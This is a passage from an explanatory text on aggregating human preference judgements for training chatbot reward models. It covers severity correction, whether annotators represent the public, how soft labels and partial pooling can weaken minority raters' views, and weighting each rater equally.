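Correction can still be fair to people with standing, because it can remove the effect of which people happened to judge which responses. Suppose 40 members of a representative panel of 100 would block a certain response, and the three members who review it all come from those 40, so the raw result is unanimous for blocking. A correction to average severity would probably reverse that result, since most of the panel would allow the response. The right correction estimates what all 100 members would have decided and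 records that 40% would block it.

Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they represent the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgements. Many projects don't meet these conditions. The InstructGPT team chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. That works when contractors are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but the developer can't then present their votes as the public's view. Soft labels from these contractors would preserve only the disagreements among them.

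A representative soft label doesn't guarantee the minority any influence on what the chatbot writes. With a 60–40 split and a β of 0.1, a language model that was equally likely to produce either response before training will produce the majority's response 98% of the time afterward. Giving the minority more influence requires separate reward models or a different rule for combining preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a voting problem and notes that rules other than plurality often need more information from annotators than a single choice.

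### Partial pooling and under-represented raters

Partial pooling can weaken minority views even when a developer means to keep them. Suppose 90 raters have a weight of 1 on response length and 10 have a weight of −1, so the average is 0.8. If each rater has judged so few pairs that the model puts their estimate halfway between what their own judgements suggest and the average, a typical minority rater's estimate becomes −0.1, which makes a strong preference for short answers look like indifference.

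Pooling also leaves severity partly uncorrected. In the earlier mixed-effects example, the model corrected only half of the apparent severity of a rater with four ratings. Suppose ten raters from one region are each a point harsher than average and have each given four ratings. After correction, their scores are still half a point too low, and averaging over the ten doesn't remove the error because it goes in the same direction for all of them. If they mostly judged answers in their own dialect, the reward model will learn to give that dialect lower rewards.

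Collecting more judgements from these raters would reduce the problem directly. The model can also pool raters towards their own group's average, but an average based on ten people is uncertain, and this treats the group's members as more alike than they may be. Developers can also use less pooling. In Raj's tests on PRISM, removing pooling altogether made predictions only slightly worse. Developers can compare these options by checking prediction errors separately for each group.

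If the raters are entitled to a say in the result, the final average should also give equal weight to each rater rather than to each judgement. Otherwise, someone who gave four ratings has only 4% as much influence as someone who gave 100.
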